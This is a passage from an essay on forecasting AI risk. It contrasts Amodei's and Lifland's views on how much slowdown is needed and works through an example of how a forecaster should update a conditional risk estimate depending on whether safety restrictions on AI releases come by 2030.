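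The larger disagreement is about how much slowing down is necessary. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Someone who cites Anthropic's delay as a reason to halve the conditional risk is therefore relying on much more than the delay.

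They also have to consider whether they already expected such measures. LEAP's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster who agrees might put the conditional risk at 2% with such a restriction and 4% without one, so today they should put it at 3%. A restriction would justify lowering it to 2%, but they would have to raise it to 4% if 2030 passed without one.
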